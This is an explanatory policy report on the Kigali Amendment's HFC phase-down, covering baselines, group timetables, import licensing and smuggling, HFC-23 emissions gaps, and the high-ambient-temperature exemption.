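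Requests like the one from Belize are uncommon. Ten of the 11 countries with approved requests raised their HFC figures, and only Brazil lowered them. The increases could be honest corrections, since a weak licensing system is more likely to miss imports than to record imports that never happened. But a country that exceeds its limit has a strong reason to look for imports it failed to count, while a country whose baseline is too high benefits from the mistake and may never look for it.

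The committee guards against exaggerated claims mainly by demanding documents. Armenia wants its baseline raised by 56 per cent, and blames the low figure on gaps in its controls, poor data on blends and online purchases it could not monitor. The committee found Armenia's evidence insufficient at four meetings in a row and is now waiting for an independent check of the baseline years, whose results are due in 2027. Somalia asked to raise its 2022 figure by 172 per cent but has struggled to get the documents released, partly because its intelligence agency keeps the records of imported chemicals.

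The demand for documents is hardest on countries in conflict. Mali could not afford a survey before it first reported, and a later one, done with financial support from UNEP, found far more HFC use. Mali has asked for a baseline 273.5 per cent higher. According to UNEP, the only proof Mali supplied was signed declarations from importers, and Mali says insecurity since 2012 has kept it from getting invoices and customs records. In July 2026 the committee asked for more evidence. Even the corrected baseline would not bring Mali into compliance, because it would be about 1.49 million tonnes, and Mali reported consumption of 1.77 million in 2024 and 1.57 million in 2025.

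## Assigning countries to groups and timetables

A country's HFC limit in a given year is a percentage of its baseline, set by a timetable. The Kigali Amendment has four timetables, two for non-Article 5 parties and two for Article 5 parties. The table combines the percentages from Article 2J and paragraph 8 qua of Article 5, using the treaty text published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. Each row applies until the year of the next row, and a dash means the group has no HFC limit yet.

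| From | Most non-Article 5 parties | Five later-starting non-Article 5 parties | Article 5, Group 1 | Article 5, Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 90% | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 90% | 95% | – | – |
| 2024 | 60% | 95% | 100% | – |
| 2025 | 60% | 65% | 100% | – |
| 2028 | 60% | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| 2029 | 30% | 30% | 90% | 100% |
| 2032 | 30% | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| 2034 | 20% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
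| 2035 | 20% | 20% | 70% | 90% |
| 2036 | 15% | 15% | 70% | 90% |
| 2037 | 15% | 15% | 70% | 80% |
| 2040 | 15% | 15% | 50% | 80% |
| 2042 | 15% | 15% | 50% | 70% |
| 2045 | 15% | 15% | 20% | 70% |
| 2047 | 15% | 15% | 20% | 15% |

The same percentages apply to production in countries that make HFCs.

Developed countries make their largest cuts early. Their limit halves in 2029 and reaches its final level in 2036. Group 1 countries may still use 90 per cent of their baseline in 2034, and their deepest cut, from 50 to 20 per cent, comes in 2045. The limit for Group 2 countries stays at 70 per cent through 2046 and drops to 15 per cent on 1 January 2047, a cut of nearly four-fifths.

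That step will be hard for air conditioning. Suppose a Group 2 country has a baseline of 1 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent and uses its whole allowance for HFC-32 air conditioners. It can use 1,037 tonnes of the gas a year through 2046, but only 222 tonnes in 2047. By then its technicians will be topping up many HFC-32 machines, so the country will need a lot of recovered gas unless it changes refrigerant again well before 2047, and the timetable gives it little reason to start early.

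Group 2 also ends at a lower level than Group 1, 15 per cent rather than 20. It appears to have accepted the lower level in exchange for the extra time, although the parties gave no explanation in the decisions they adopted in Kigali.

### Four limits for the same past use

The next table applies each timetable to the previous section's imaginary country, which used an average of 10 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year in its baseline years and had an HCFC baseline of 5 million. The last column gives the total the country may consume from 2028, when Group 2's freeze begins, to 2046, the year before Group 2's final cut.

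| Timetable | Baseline (million tonnes) | Share allowed in 2035 | Limit in 2035 (million tonnes) | Total allowed, 2028–2046 (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most non-Article 5 parties | 10.75 | 20% | 2.15 | 45 |
| Five later-starting parties | 11.25 | 20% | 2.25 | 47 |
| Article 5, Group 1 | 13.25 | 70% | 9.3 | 170 |
| Article 5, Group 2 | 13.25 | 90% | 11.9 | 212 |

In 2035 the Group 2 country may consume more than five times as much as the developed one. Nearly all of this gap comes from the percentage of its baseline that each may consume, since the largest baseline is only 23 per cent above the smallest.

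The example understates Group 2's advantage over Group 1 because it assumes the same HFC use in every set of baseline years. A country whose use is growing also gets a larger baseline from Group 2's later years.

### How countries got their places

The division between Article 5 and non-Article 5 parties is older than the amendment. Until 1 January 1999, a developing country could qualify for Article 5 if it used little CFC per person. The Kigali negotiators kept this division without reconsidering which countries were developing.

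They then made one timetable on each side the default and wrote a slower one beside it. The slower ones begin with the words "the Parties may decide", and the treaty text contains no country names. The names are in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVIII/2*, which the parties adopted alongside the amendment in 2016:

- The five later-starting non-Article 5 parties are Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan.
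- The ten Group 2 parties are Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

Because the lists are in a decision, the Meeting of the Parties can add a country without amending the treaty or waiting for governments to ratify the change. Iran, Iraq, Qatar, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan are on the lists but had still not joined the amendment in November 2026, according to allAfrica's news report *Rwanda*.

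A country's group also affects which of its factories can get money from the Multilateral Fund. The Fund will not pay to convert production lines installed after a cut-off date, which the parties set at 1 January 2020 for countries with baseline years 2020–2022 and 1 January 2024 for Group 2. Without such a date, a company could build a line for HFCs and then collect money for converting it.

### The reasons for the slower timetables

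The 2016 UNEP meeting report records several practical reasons why delegates from developing countries wanted more time. Large firms that made insulating foam were already switching to cyclopentane, a flammable hydrocarbon, but some delegates objected that small and medium-sized firms, which made up most companies in developing countries, could not. Lambert Kuijpers, who co-chaired the expert task force, agreed and said that HFOs were not yet affordable for these firms. He expected prices to fall, but nobody could predict by how much because so many substitutes were new. These points explain why Article 5 parties as a whole got later dates than developed countries, but not why ten of them got later dates than the rest.

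Ten years later, the Ozone Secretariat explained that Group 2 was created because some substitutes available in 2016 worked less well in extreme heat, and manufacturers needed time to develop better ones. Climate can only be part of the reason. In the decision that set up Group 2, the parties also listed 34 hot countries that may apply for a separate exemption. Nine of the Group 2 countries are on that list, but India is not. The other 25 hot countries, including Chad, Mali and Niger, are in Group 1 and had to freeze their consumption in 2024.

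Expected growth probably mattered as well as heat, since the parties allowed for a later freeze in Group 2 "to address growth above a certain threshold". Bargaining power may also have mattered, because India and Saudi Arabia are large markets for cooling and the parties wanted them in the agreement.

According to a meeting report by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, a delegate in July 2026 described the five later-starting countries as non-Article 5 parties that had received help from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects. They could not draw on the Multilateral Fund, which pays only for Article 5 parties. The same delegate said that the parties had never set criteria for the slower timetable and that the five countries had "self-identified", meaning that they asked for it and nobody objected.

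### Lists and criteria

Listing countries by name was a sensible choice in 2016, partly because negotiators could not have sorted them by HFC use per head. Kuijpers told them that no figures for individual countries existed. The list also gave every government and manufacturer a fixed deadline. Under a yearly test, a country could cross the threshold and have its deadline brought forward by a decade after its factories had already invested. It would also have a reason to keep its reported figure just under the threshold.

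The parties could have used income per head instead, which would have produced very different groups. In 2035, Qatar, one of the richest countries in the world, may use 90 per cent of its baseline if it joins, while Tajikistan, one of the poorest in Central Asia, may use 20 per cent. Armenia, an Article 5 party, may use 70 per cent that year, while neighbouring Azerbaijan, a non-Article 5 party, may use 20 per cent.

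Objective criteria can also give poor results. The Article 5 test was numerical, and it now sorts countries by what they consumed in the last century. The larger fault in both methods is that neither the treaty nor the decision sets a date for reviewing the groups.

This default matters most for China, which is in Group 1 because the parties did not put it on the Group 2 list. In Group 2, China would have had no limit on production or consumption until 2028, and its baseline years would have been 2024–2026.

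China's limits are high even though it is in Group 1. In 2024 it could consume HFCs equivalent to about 900 million tonnes of CO2 and the United States about 180 million, roughly similar amounts per head. In 2035 their limits will be 630 million and 60 million, so China will be able to consume around two and a half times as much per head as the United States.

No rule moves China, or any other country, to a faster timetable as it grows richer. Article 5 status has no income ceiling, and the 1999 cut-off means a country can't lose it by using more refrigerant. Under the treaty, Article 5 parties "shall be entitled" to delay their cuts, so a government could choose to cut faster. If the other parties wanted China to cut sooner, they would have to negotiate a change to the Group 1 timetable, which would also tighten the limits for Nepal and Mali, or agree on a special rule with China's consent.

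The State of Palestine has asked the parties to recognise it as an Article 5 party so that it can receive money from the Multilateral Fund. The discussions have centred on whether it has ratified the necessary amendments and supplied the data that Article 5 requires, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2026). In 2025 the parties postponed the question at Palestine's request and placed it on the agenda for November 2026.

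### Joining after the cuts have begun

A country that ratifies late joins the timetable at the step then in force and follows the same dates as the rest of its group. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Looking back on 2025* gives the examples of Nepal, Brunei, Mauritania, the Central African Republic and Saint Kitts and Nevis, which joined in 2025, after the Group 1 freeze had started. A late joiner must also have accepted the Protocol's 1999 Beijing Amendment, or accept it at the same time.

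A country that joins late does not have to make up for what it consumed before joining, but it must meet the current limit at once. This hardly affects an Article 5 country that joins now, because its first limit is its full baseline. A developed country can face a severe cut. If the country in the example stayed out until 2029, it would have to drop immediately from whatever it was using to 3.2 million tonnes, less than a third of its past average of 10 million. The longer it waited, the steeper the drop would be. Iran, Iraq and Qatar have lost nothing by waiting so far, because Group 2's limits don't begin until 2028.

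The amendment took effect for Azerbaijan on 22 February 2026, when the main developed-country limit had already fallen to 60 per cent of the baseline. The International Institute of Refrigeration mistakenly counts Azerbaijan among the Article 5 countries with a 2024 freeze. The parties classified it as a non-Article 5 party in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXV/10*, which dealt with its failure to meet its HCFC limit in 2011. Azerbaijan had missed that limit even though the Global Environment Facility had approved $9.7 million to help it comply.

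In a note circulated by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, Azerbaijan told the other parties that the cuts had begun before it joined and asked how the slower timetable of the five countries should apply to it. In July 2026 it proposed a decision that would give it that timetable. Its representative argued that the country had to set an HFC baseline, write new rules and plan for new technology while finishing its phase-out of HCFCs by 2030. Several delegations agreed. Others were open to the idea but wanted better reasons, and one observed that the timetables converge in 2029, so the change might make little difference.

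The arithmetic largely supports that delegate. The slower timetable would allow the example country 7.3 million tonnes a year until the end of 2028, compared with 6.45 million under the main one. From 2029 the percentage cuts are identical. A small difference would remain permanently, because the five countries may count a larger share of their HCFC baseline. This adds 4.7 per cent to every later limit in the example, and would add more for a country that had relied heavily on HCFCs.

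The parties forwarded the proposal to their November 2026 meeting. They have no agreed test for deciding it, because the original five countries never had to pass one. Azerbaijan's circumstances resemble those of the five, and if the parties treat that as sufficient, they will find it hard to refuse a similar country that applies in 2030.

### Changing the timetables

The parties can change any of the percentages or dates by adjustment, which needs no new ratification. Under Article 2 of the Protocol, the Secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. If the parties try and fail to reach consensus, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the Article 5 parties voting and a majority of the others. Developed countries or developing countries can therefore block a change by voting together,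 but the ten Group 2 countries could not do so by themselves. The new limits normally take effect six months after the United Nations notifies governments.

Paragraph 8 qua makes both Article 5 timetables "subject to any adjustments" of Article 2J, so the adjustment procedure covers them too. An adjustment to the HFC limits would bind only countries that have joined the Kigali Amendment, since the others have no HFC limits to adjust.

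In 2007 the parties used the adjustment procedure to bring the phase-out of HCFCs in developing countries forward from 2040 to 2030. They could also bring forward the last cuts under Kigali, or split Group 2's drop from 70 to 15 per cent of its baseline into smaller steps. But an adjustment can also loosen a limit, so a country that doubts it can meet a deadline may prefer to campaign for more time.

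To inform these decisions, the parties asked the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), the Protocol's expert panel, to review the alternatives to HFCs in 2022 and every five years after that, so the next review is due in 2027. Even after a favourable review, a government still has to propose an adjustment and persuade the others before the parties can tighten any limit.

### A later freeze for Group 2

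For Group 2 alone, the parties also asked TEAP in *Decision XXVIII/2* to review the available technology four or five years before 2028. They could then consider postponing the group's freeze by two years if growth in the relevant sectors exceeded "a certain threshold", which they did not specify.

In the example, the formula gives the country a baseline of 13.25 million tonnes, which leaves it room to grow above its average use of 10 million. If its HFC use rises by 5 per cent a year from 2024, it will reach the baseline in 2031. At 10 per cent a year, it will reach it in 2028, when the freeze begins. At 15 per cent, it would exceed the baseline by 14 per cent in 2028 and by 31 per cent in 2029. A freeze in 2028 is therefore a problem mainly for countries whose HFC use is growing by more than about 10 per cent a year, and a smaller problem if they are also moving to HFC-32, which uses up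 the limit more slowly.

TEAP included the review in its May 2024 progress report. The parties responded later that year in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/10*. They noted that demand for cooling equipment could be considerable in several Group 2 countries, but they did not postpone the freeze. To "prepare for the hydrofluorocarbon freeze", they asked TEAP for an update in its 2026 assessment on what stops Group 2 countries from adopting lower-GWP alternatives, what the alternatives cost and how safety standards treat them.

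The November 2026 agenda listed 14 items before "other matters", and none concerned a postponement. One more yearly meeting should take place before 1 January 2028, so a Group 2 country could still request a postponement in 2027, when TEAP's update would be available.

India, the largest country in the group, is acting as though the freeze date will hold. Its government has told national and state authorities to stop granting environmental clearances for new or additional HFC production after 31 December 2027, according to The Indian Express' *No new clearances for HFC production in India after 2027*. Companies can still seek approval for new plants until the day before the freeze. *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (Zaelke and Osho, The Indian Express, 2026) cites a projection that India's demand for cooling will more than double by 2035 under current policies. If growth is steady, that is well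 under 10 per cent a year, which suggests that India could manage the freeze without a postponement.

### Results so far

Compliance with the first limits has been good. The Ozone Secretariat reports that all but one of the non-Article 5 parties cut their HFCs by 10 per cent in 2019 and 40 per cent in 2024, as their timetable required. Almost all Group 1 countries stayed within their baselines in 2024, although a few did so only because their baselines were corrected afterwards.

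The EIA's count of 14 developing countries above their baselines doesn't contradict this outright, because it included data for 2023, when no limit applied. But eight of the 14 were above their baselines even though they already had an approved plan for reducing HFCs under the Multilateral Fund, and five more had money to prepare one.

These early limits were also easy for Article 5 countries, since the baseline was generous and few of them had to cut anything to meet the freeze. Group 1's first reduction, of 10 per cent, comes in 2029, one year before the same countries must stop using HCFCs. Some companies will change refrigerant twice. The parties foresaw this in 2016 and agreed that the Fund could pay for the second change, including for firms that had moved from HCFCs to strong HFCs at their own expense before 2025.

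Paying for all this will be difficult. A TEAP task force estimated in May 2026 that the Multilateral Fund would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion for 2027–2029, including $702 million to $1.05 billion for HFCs. In November the parties agreed on $695 million, according to allAfrica, with $335 million of it carried over from earlier years. The estimate may have been too high, and the parties had asked the task force for lower scenarios based on countries' latest reported consumption. Even so, the Fund will have about half the low end of the original estimate for the three years when Group 1 must make its first cut and Group 2 must begin its freeze. Countries that miss those limits will be able to argue that they did not receive the money they were promised.

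## Licensing trade and reporting the figures

Most countries make no HFCs, so their consumption is what they import minus what they export. Their governments can keep within their limits only if they know how much gas crosses the border. The Kigali Amendment therefore requires every member to license HFC imports and exports.

Paragraph 2 bis of Article 4B, in the treaty text published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, requires each party to run a licensing system for imports and exports of HFCs, whether the gas is new, used, recycled or reclaimed. Recycled gas has had a basic cleaning, while reclaimed gas meets roughly the same standard as new gas. The deadline was 1 January 2019, or three months after the amendment takes effect for a country, if that is later. Azerbaijan joined late, so its deadline was 22 May 2026. An Article 5 party that was not ready could wait until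 1 January 2021.

Governments already had some practice with licensing. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), the parties agreed in 1997 to license trade in ozone-depleting chemicals.

Group 1's baseline years began in 2020, when a country that used the whole two-year delay still had no HFC licences. Customs records could not fill the gap, because until 2022 the World Customs Organization's international list of codes for traded goods put most HFCs under one general heading. Unless a country had added finer codes of its own, its records did not distinguish HFC-32 from HFC-125, which counts for five times as much. This helps to explain why so many Group 1 countries later had to correct their figures.

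### One shipment

Suppose an importer in a Group 1 country orders 10 tonnes of R-410A from China in March 2027. The importer applies to the national ozone unit, the government office that administers the treaty, and states the gas, the weight and the supplier. R-410A has a GWP of 2,087.5, so the shipment counts as 20,875 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. If the country has import quotas, the officer checks that the importer has enough quota left before issuing the licence. The supplier needs an export licence from the Chinese authorities. Many governments also use an informal UNEP scheme in which the exporting country's officer asks the importing country's officer to confirm the order before approving the export.

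At the port, customs officers compare the licence with the declaration, the invoice and the cylinders. They can weigh the cylinders and, if they have a refrigerant identifier (a portable device that analyses a small sample), check what is inside. If only 9 tonnes arrive, customs should tell the ozone unit, because the country's consumption depends on the amount imported, not the amount licensed.

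After the year ends, the ozone unit adds up the imports and exports of each gas. Article 7 requires every party to send these figures to the Ozone Secretariat within nine months, along with any amounts its factories produced, destroyed or used as raw material. The figures for 2027 are due by 30 September 2028. The Secretariat converts the tonnes into CO2 equivalents, calculates consumption and compares it with the country's limit. If the country has exceeded its limit, the Protocol's compliance committee takes up the case, and the parties could adopt a decision in November 2028, 20 months after the shipment arrived.

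That decision is usually a request for an explanation and a plan to return to compliance. The parties went further in November 2025, when they suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs, the first time they had suspended a member's right to trade in a controlled substance.

Like new gas, used or reclaimed gas needs a licence, and governments report shipments of it. But under a rule the parties adopted in 1992, these shipments don't count towards consumption, so a dishonest importer has a reason to label new gas as reclaimed. Some governments have yet to tell the Secretariat whether their licensing systems cover used gas.

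### National quotas

The treaty requires licences but leaves each government to decide how to stay under its ceiling. A government that licensed everyone who applied could find out the following spring that the country had imported too much, so in practice most countries with a binding limit also need quotas. Rwanda combines an electronic licensing system with import quotas and regular training for customs officers, according to allAfrica.

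The United States and the European Union both divide their HFC totals among companies, largely according to past business. Under the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020, the US Environmental Protection Agency issues free allowances, each worth one tonne of CO2 equivalent. For 2024 to 2028, it bases a company's share on the average of its three highest years between 2011 and 2019. Importers use consumption allowances, while manufacturers use both production and consumption allowances, matching the treaty's separate limits on production and consumption. The EU's 2024 regulation on fluorinated gases limits what companies may put on the European market. The European Commission recalculates their shares every three years and charges 3 euros per tonne of CO2 equivalent. The main difference is that a company needs no US allowance to import an air conditioner that already contains refrigerant,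 whereas in the EU that refrigerant must fit under the quota. The treaty doesn't count such gas as an import, so the EU rule is stricter than the treaty, and it stops manufacturers from avoiding the quota by filling their machines abroad.

### Wrong codes, false labels and missing imports

The simplest way past a quota is to declare the gas as something else. If an importer declares 10 tonnes of R-404A as HFC-32, the shipment uses 6,750 tonnes of quota when it should use about 39,000. If the importer declares it as isobutane or an HFO, which the treaty does not limit, the shipment uses none. The newer customs codes don't prevent this, because an officer who checks only the paperwork sees a valid code.

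False labels on cylinders can also kill people. In 2011, refrigerated shipping containers exploded and killed at least three workers after technicians serviced them with gas sold as HFC-134a. The gas contained methyl chloride, which reacts with aluminium parts. At the parties' meeting in Kigali in November 2026, a group of civil-society organisations warned that illegal and mislabelled refrigerants were putting technicians across Africa at risk, according to KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*. The UN Industrial Development Organization is supplying five centres in Rwanda with equipment to identify and reclaim refrigerants, which should make both kinds of fraud easier to catch.

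Gas smuggled past customs should still appear in the exporting country's records. Suppose country A makes 1,000 tonnes of HFC-134a and exports 500 of them to country B, but B records imports of only 320 tonnes. A's consumption is 1,000 − 500 = 500 tonnes and B's is 320. The other 180 tonnes, equivalent to about 257,000 tonnes of CO2, count toward neither country's consumption, so both may appear compliant.

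Such a gap can have causes other than smuggling. Gas that left A in December may have arrived in January, or B may have sent it on to a third country from a free trade zone without recording it. The Secretariat often lacks the information to identify the cause. Parties should report where their exports go, but reporting where imports come from is voluntary and many don't do it, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Draft decisions for consideration by the Thirty-Eighth Meeting of the Parties* (2026). If B gives a single import total, an officer can't compare it with what A, C and D each say they sent.

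The EU has the best-known smuggling problem. In 2018 it cut its quota from 93 to 63 per cent of its baseline, and the prices of some refrigerants rose several-fold, while gas stayed cheap in neighbouring countries that had no such limit. In *Doors Wide Open* (2019), the EIA estimated from customs data that illegal imports in 2018 came to as much as 16.3 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent, about 16 per cent of that year's quota. EFCTC, whose members lose sales to smugglers, has estimated that the 2018 figure could have been up to about twice as high. In 2021 the EIA estimated that illegal trade was equivalent to 20 to 30 per cent of the legal market.

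These figures are rough. They rely heavily on mismatches in trade records, which have the weaknesses just described, and both organisations were campaigning for stricter enforcement. The figures also predate the new customs codes and the EU's 2024 regulation. Together, though, they suggest that once a quota is tight, smuggling can offset a substantial part of a cut. Most Article 5 countries do not yet have tight quotas, because their first limits were generous. Group 1's cuts in 2029 and 2035 will give smugglers a better market, in countries with fewer customs officers to stop them.

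The EU's 2007 ban on disposable refrigerant cylinders makes inspection easier, because an inspector who finds one for sale knows without a laboratory test that the sale is illegal. The US agency tried to introduce a similar ban, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 2023.

### The 2026 proposals

Two groups of countries brought plans for better licensing to the parties' working group in Bangkok in July 2026. Cameroon spoke for the African Group, which wanted the Secretariat to do more of the practical work:

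- report on tools for tracking gas through the supply chain, including on online marketplaces
- write standard procedures for detecting illegal trade, managing seizures and applying sanctions
- draw up a checklist of what an effective licensing system contains
- study the cost of open-source licensing software that would connect to customs systems

The group also wanted the Multilateral Fund to assess how much more training developing countries needed. The group's representative argued that parties had been collecting information on illegal trade since 2002 and should now take more concrete action, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

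Canada presented the other plan with Australia, the EU, Norway and Switzerland. It overlapped with the African plan on the checklist, but would give governments more to do. They would report the sources of their imports, track gas in free trade zones and include those movements in their Article 7 reports. Where feasible, they would check companies' reports against customs data. The Secretariat would also tell all parties which countries had missed the 30 September deadline.

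Reporting the sources of imports would do the most to explain gaps like the 180 tonnes above. It would take very little extra work for a country with electronic licences, because the supplier's name is already on the application. Tracking trans-shipped gas is harder, and some delegates in Bangkok doubted it was feasible.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that Bangladesh, China, India, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and several other developing countries agreed that licensing mattered but wanted any new measures to be voluntary. India thought that publishing names could seem punitive and, with wide support, asked for money and technical help instead. Argentina didn't want countries with long-established systems to have to change them. The chair of the negotiating group suggested merging the two texts, but delegates were reluctant, and the working group sent both to the Kigali meeting.

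In Kigali the parties could not agree on whether the Secretariat should prepare detailed reports on illegal trade that covered online marketplaces, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). This was among the milder proposals, since such reports place no duty on any government. Online sales are also a known weakness, and Armenia blames them for some of its baseline errors.

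### The missing HFC-23

Licences do little to limit HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22, because most of it is never traded. Plants usually generate between 1.5 and 4 per cent as much HFC-23 as HCFC-22 by weight. At 3 per cent, a plant that makes 50,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year generates 1,500 tonnes of HFC-23, equivalent to 22 million tonnes of CO2. If the plant's incinerator breaks down for a month and it vents the gas, it emits 1.85 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent, slightly more than Guinea's annual HFC baseline.

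Governments must make plants destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable, using a technology that the parties have approved. The technology must destroy at least 99.99 per cent of the gas that enters it. Rotary kilns and argon plasma arcs are approved for HFC-23, but cement kilns, which may burn other HFCs, are not. Under Article 7, governments report each plant's emissions, including leaks, vented gas and whatever gets through the destruction unit, but excluding gas that the plant captures for use, destruction or storage.

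The wording sets no minimum share of HFC-23 that must reach the destruction unit, so a government has some room to argue that a breakdown made destruction impracticable. Each plant's figure also depends largely on what its operator measures or calculates. But scientists can check the total independently, because HFC-23 stays in the air for about 228 years and nearly all of it accumulates. Each additional part per trillion in the atmosphere represents about 12,400 tonnes, so they can calculate the world's yearly emissions from the rise in concentration, with a small correction for the gas that breaks down.

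The two methods give very different results. India and China, the main sources, announced programmes in 2015 to destroy their HFC-23, and by their figures global emissions should have fallen by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017. Stanley, Say, Mühle and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, found from air samples that emissions had instead risen to a record 15,900 tonnes in 2018. Adam, Western, Mühle and colleagues continued the series in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024), estimating that emissions peaked at 17,300 tonnes in 2019 and fell to 14,000 in 2023. Their estimate for 2021 was five times what governments reported.

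At the treaty's global warming potential, the 14,000 tonnes are equivalent to 207 million tonnes of CO2, more than the United States' 2024 consumption limit for all HFCs combined. The margin of error on the 2023 estimate is about 900 tonnes, far too small to explain the gap.

One explanation is that some destruction units run less often, or less well, than their owners report. Regional estimates suggest this too. Adam and colleagues also estimated emissions from eastern China, where much of the world's HCFC-22 is made, and found them substantially higher than the reported figures. The technology seems to work. In *Effective realization of abatement measures can reduce HFC-23 emissions*, Rust, Vollmer, Henne and colleagues (2024) tested it at a fluoropolymer factory in the Netherlands. They released a tracer gas at the site, compared it with the HFC-23 detected downwind, and found that the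 factory was emitting very little.

Some HFC-23 may also come from processes that the reports leave out. For instance, it forms when factories turn HCFC-22 into tetrafluoroethylene, the raw material for non-stick coatings. Adam and colleagues concluded that such sources probably explain only a small part of the gap, although their estimate was very uncertain. Plants may also calculate their emissions differently from one another, and the parties have asked governments with HCFC-22 plants to explain their methods.

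The problem will continue after countries stop using HCFCs as refrigerants in 2030, because the treaty doesn't limit HCFC-22 that factories use as raw material. The parties' expert committee on chemicals reported in July 2026 that this use was growing. A negotiating group on raw-material uses did not reach agreement in November 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). That same week the parties asked their scientific and technical panels for a further report on HFC-23, and a year later in Kigali they adopted another decision on its emissions, according to EcoPortal.

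In 2018 scientists reported from air measurements that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, although all countries should have stopped making it by 2010. They were able to trace much of the increase to eastern China because stations in South Korea and Japan lie downwind. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities stepped up inspections. Large parts of the world have no such station, so scientists can see that the global total is too high but can't tell which country is responsible.

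The Secretariat and its advisers have identified ten locations for new stations, and are giving priority to southern and south-east Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East and central South America. Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam have each offered to host one, and the EU is trying to raise 4.5 million euros for at least three. Saudi Arabia and India insisted in July 2026 that hosting must be voluntary and that the stations must not be used for policing. In Kigali, possible hosts were still worried about their legal liability and control of the data.

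## Granting the exemption for hot countries

The Kigali Amendment lets some hot countries exceed their HFC limits. In 2016 the parties listed 34 countries that do not have to count the HFCs they need for three types of air conditioner towards their limits. Eight countries gave notice that they would use this exemption, but all eight had withdrawn from it by September 2025.

### What heat does to an air conditioner

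In an air conditioner, the refrigerant evaporates indoors, where it absorbs heat. A compressor then squeezes the gas, which condenses outdoors and gives the heat up. It can only do so if it is hotter than the outside air, typically by about 15°C. On a 35°C day it therefore condenses at about 50°C, and on a 50°C day at about 65°C. The larger this lift in temperature, the less heat the machine can move for each unit of electricity. With temperatures in kelvin, the theoretical maximum is:

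Maximum efficiency = evaporating temperature ÷ (condensing temperature − evaporating temperature)

If the refrigerant evaporates at 10°C (283 K), the maximum is 283 ÷ 40 = 7.1 on the milder day and 283 ÷ 55 = 5.1 on the hotter one, a fall of 27 per cent. Real machines fall well short of both figures, but they also lose efficiency as the lift grows. More heat also enters the building on the hotter day, so the machine has more heat to remove. The loss of efficiency also depends on the refrigerant's critical temperature, according to a fact sheet on the exemption, *7884-E-Kigali FS09 High Ambient Temp*.

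A gas above its critical temperature will not turn into liquid at any pressure. As the condensing temperature nears that point, each kilogram of refrigerant carries less heat, and the machine loses cooling capacity and efficiency.

| Refrigerant | Critical temperature | Margin when condensing at 65°C | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCFC-22 | 96°C | 31°C | Damages ozone |
| R-410A | 71°C | 6°C | High GWP (2,088) |
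| HFC-32 | 78°C | 13°C | Mildly flammable; compressor runs hotter |
| Propane | 97°C | 32°C | Highly flammable |
| Carbon dioxide | 31°C | None | Cannot condense on a hot day |

R-410A is itself badly suited to extreme heat. HFC-32 has a wider margin below its critical temperature, and propane's is as wide as HCFC-22's, so thermodynamics alone is a poor reason to keep buying R-410A.

Fire risk is often the greater obstacle. Hot buildings need bigger air conditioners, which hold more refrigerant, and safety standards limit how much flammable refrigerant a machine may contain for a room of a given size. In the decision that created the exemption, the parties therefore stressed the need to keep international safety standards up to date, including IEC 60335-2-40, which covers air conditioners.

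The options have improved since then. The Ozone Secretariat now describes propane as suitable for smaller room air conditioners and HFC-32 as workable for larger systems. Engineers have also made carbon dioxide refrigeration perform better in warm climates, for instance by adding ejectors, which recover some of the energy in the high-pressure gas. But the Secretariat still considers some alternatives less effective in hot countries.

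### Who qualifies

The rules are in paragraphs 26 to 37 of Decision XXVIII/2, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. To use the exemption, a country must meet four requirements:

1. It has had, on average over ten consecutive years, at least two months a year with a peak monthly average temperature above 35°C.
2. Its name is on the list of 34 countries attached to the decision.
3. The gas is for one of three types of air conditioner.
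4. It has notified the Secretariat at least a year before its HFC freeze.

The temperature test averages each day's highest temperature over the month and over the whole area of the country. A country would just pass if it had three months above 35°C in each of five of the ten years and one month in each of the other five.

Averaging by area gives empty desert the same weight as a crowded city, although people need cooling where they live. A country with very hot cities can fail to qualify because of its mountains. This may be why India is not on the list, but the parties did not publish the figures for each country.

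The list was also fixed in 2016, so another country that warms enough to pass the test will need a new decision to be added. The parties asked TEAP to recommend types of equipment to add or remove, but they set up no similar procedure for countries.

The three types of equipment are:

- multi-split air conditioners, in which one outdoor unit serves several indoor ones
- split ducted air conditioners, which have an outdoor unit and an indoor unit that blows cooled air through ducts
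- ducted commercial packaged air conditioners, which have all the machinery in one casing, often on a roof

These machines tend to hold more gas than a single wall-mounted unit, and a leak can reach several rooms through the pipes or ducts, so flammable refrigerants are harder to use in them. The list does not include ordinary wall units, refrigerators or car air conditioners.

C2ES (2016), an American climate policy institute, recommended a similar design seven months before the Kigali meeting, with clear criteria for what counts as hot and a list of the uses that lack alternatives. It pointed to the Protocol's exemption for laboratory chemicals, which covers a general category of use without requiring separate applications. The parties had narrowed that exemption by removing uses as acceptable alternatives became available.

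### Group 2 and the exemption

Group 2 and the exemption cover different sets of countries. India is in Group 2 but not on the list of 34, and the listed countries in Group 1 could get relief for their air conditioners only through the exemption. The Secretariat's tenth-anniversary note makes the two easy to confuse by describing Group 2 as ten high-ambient-temperature countries.

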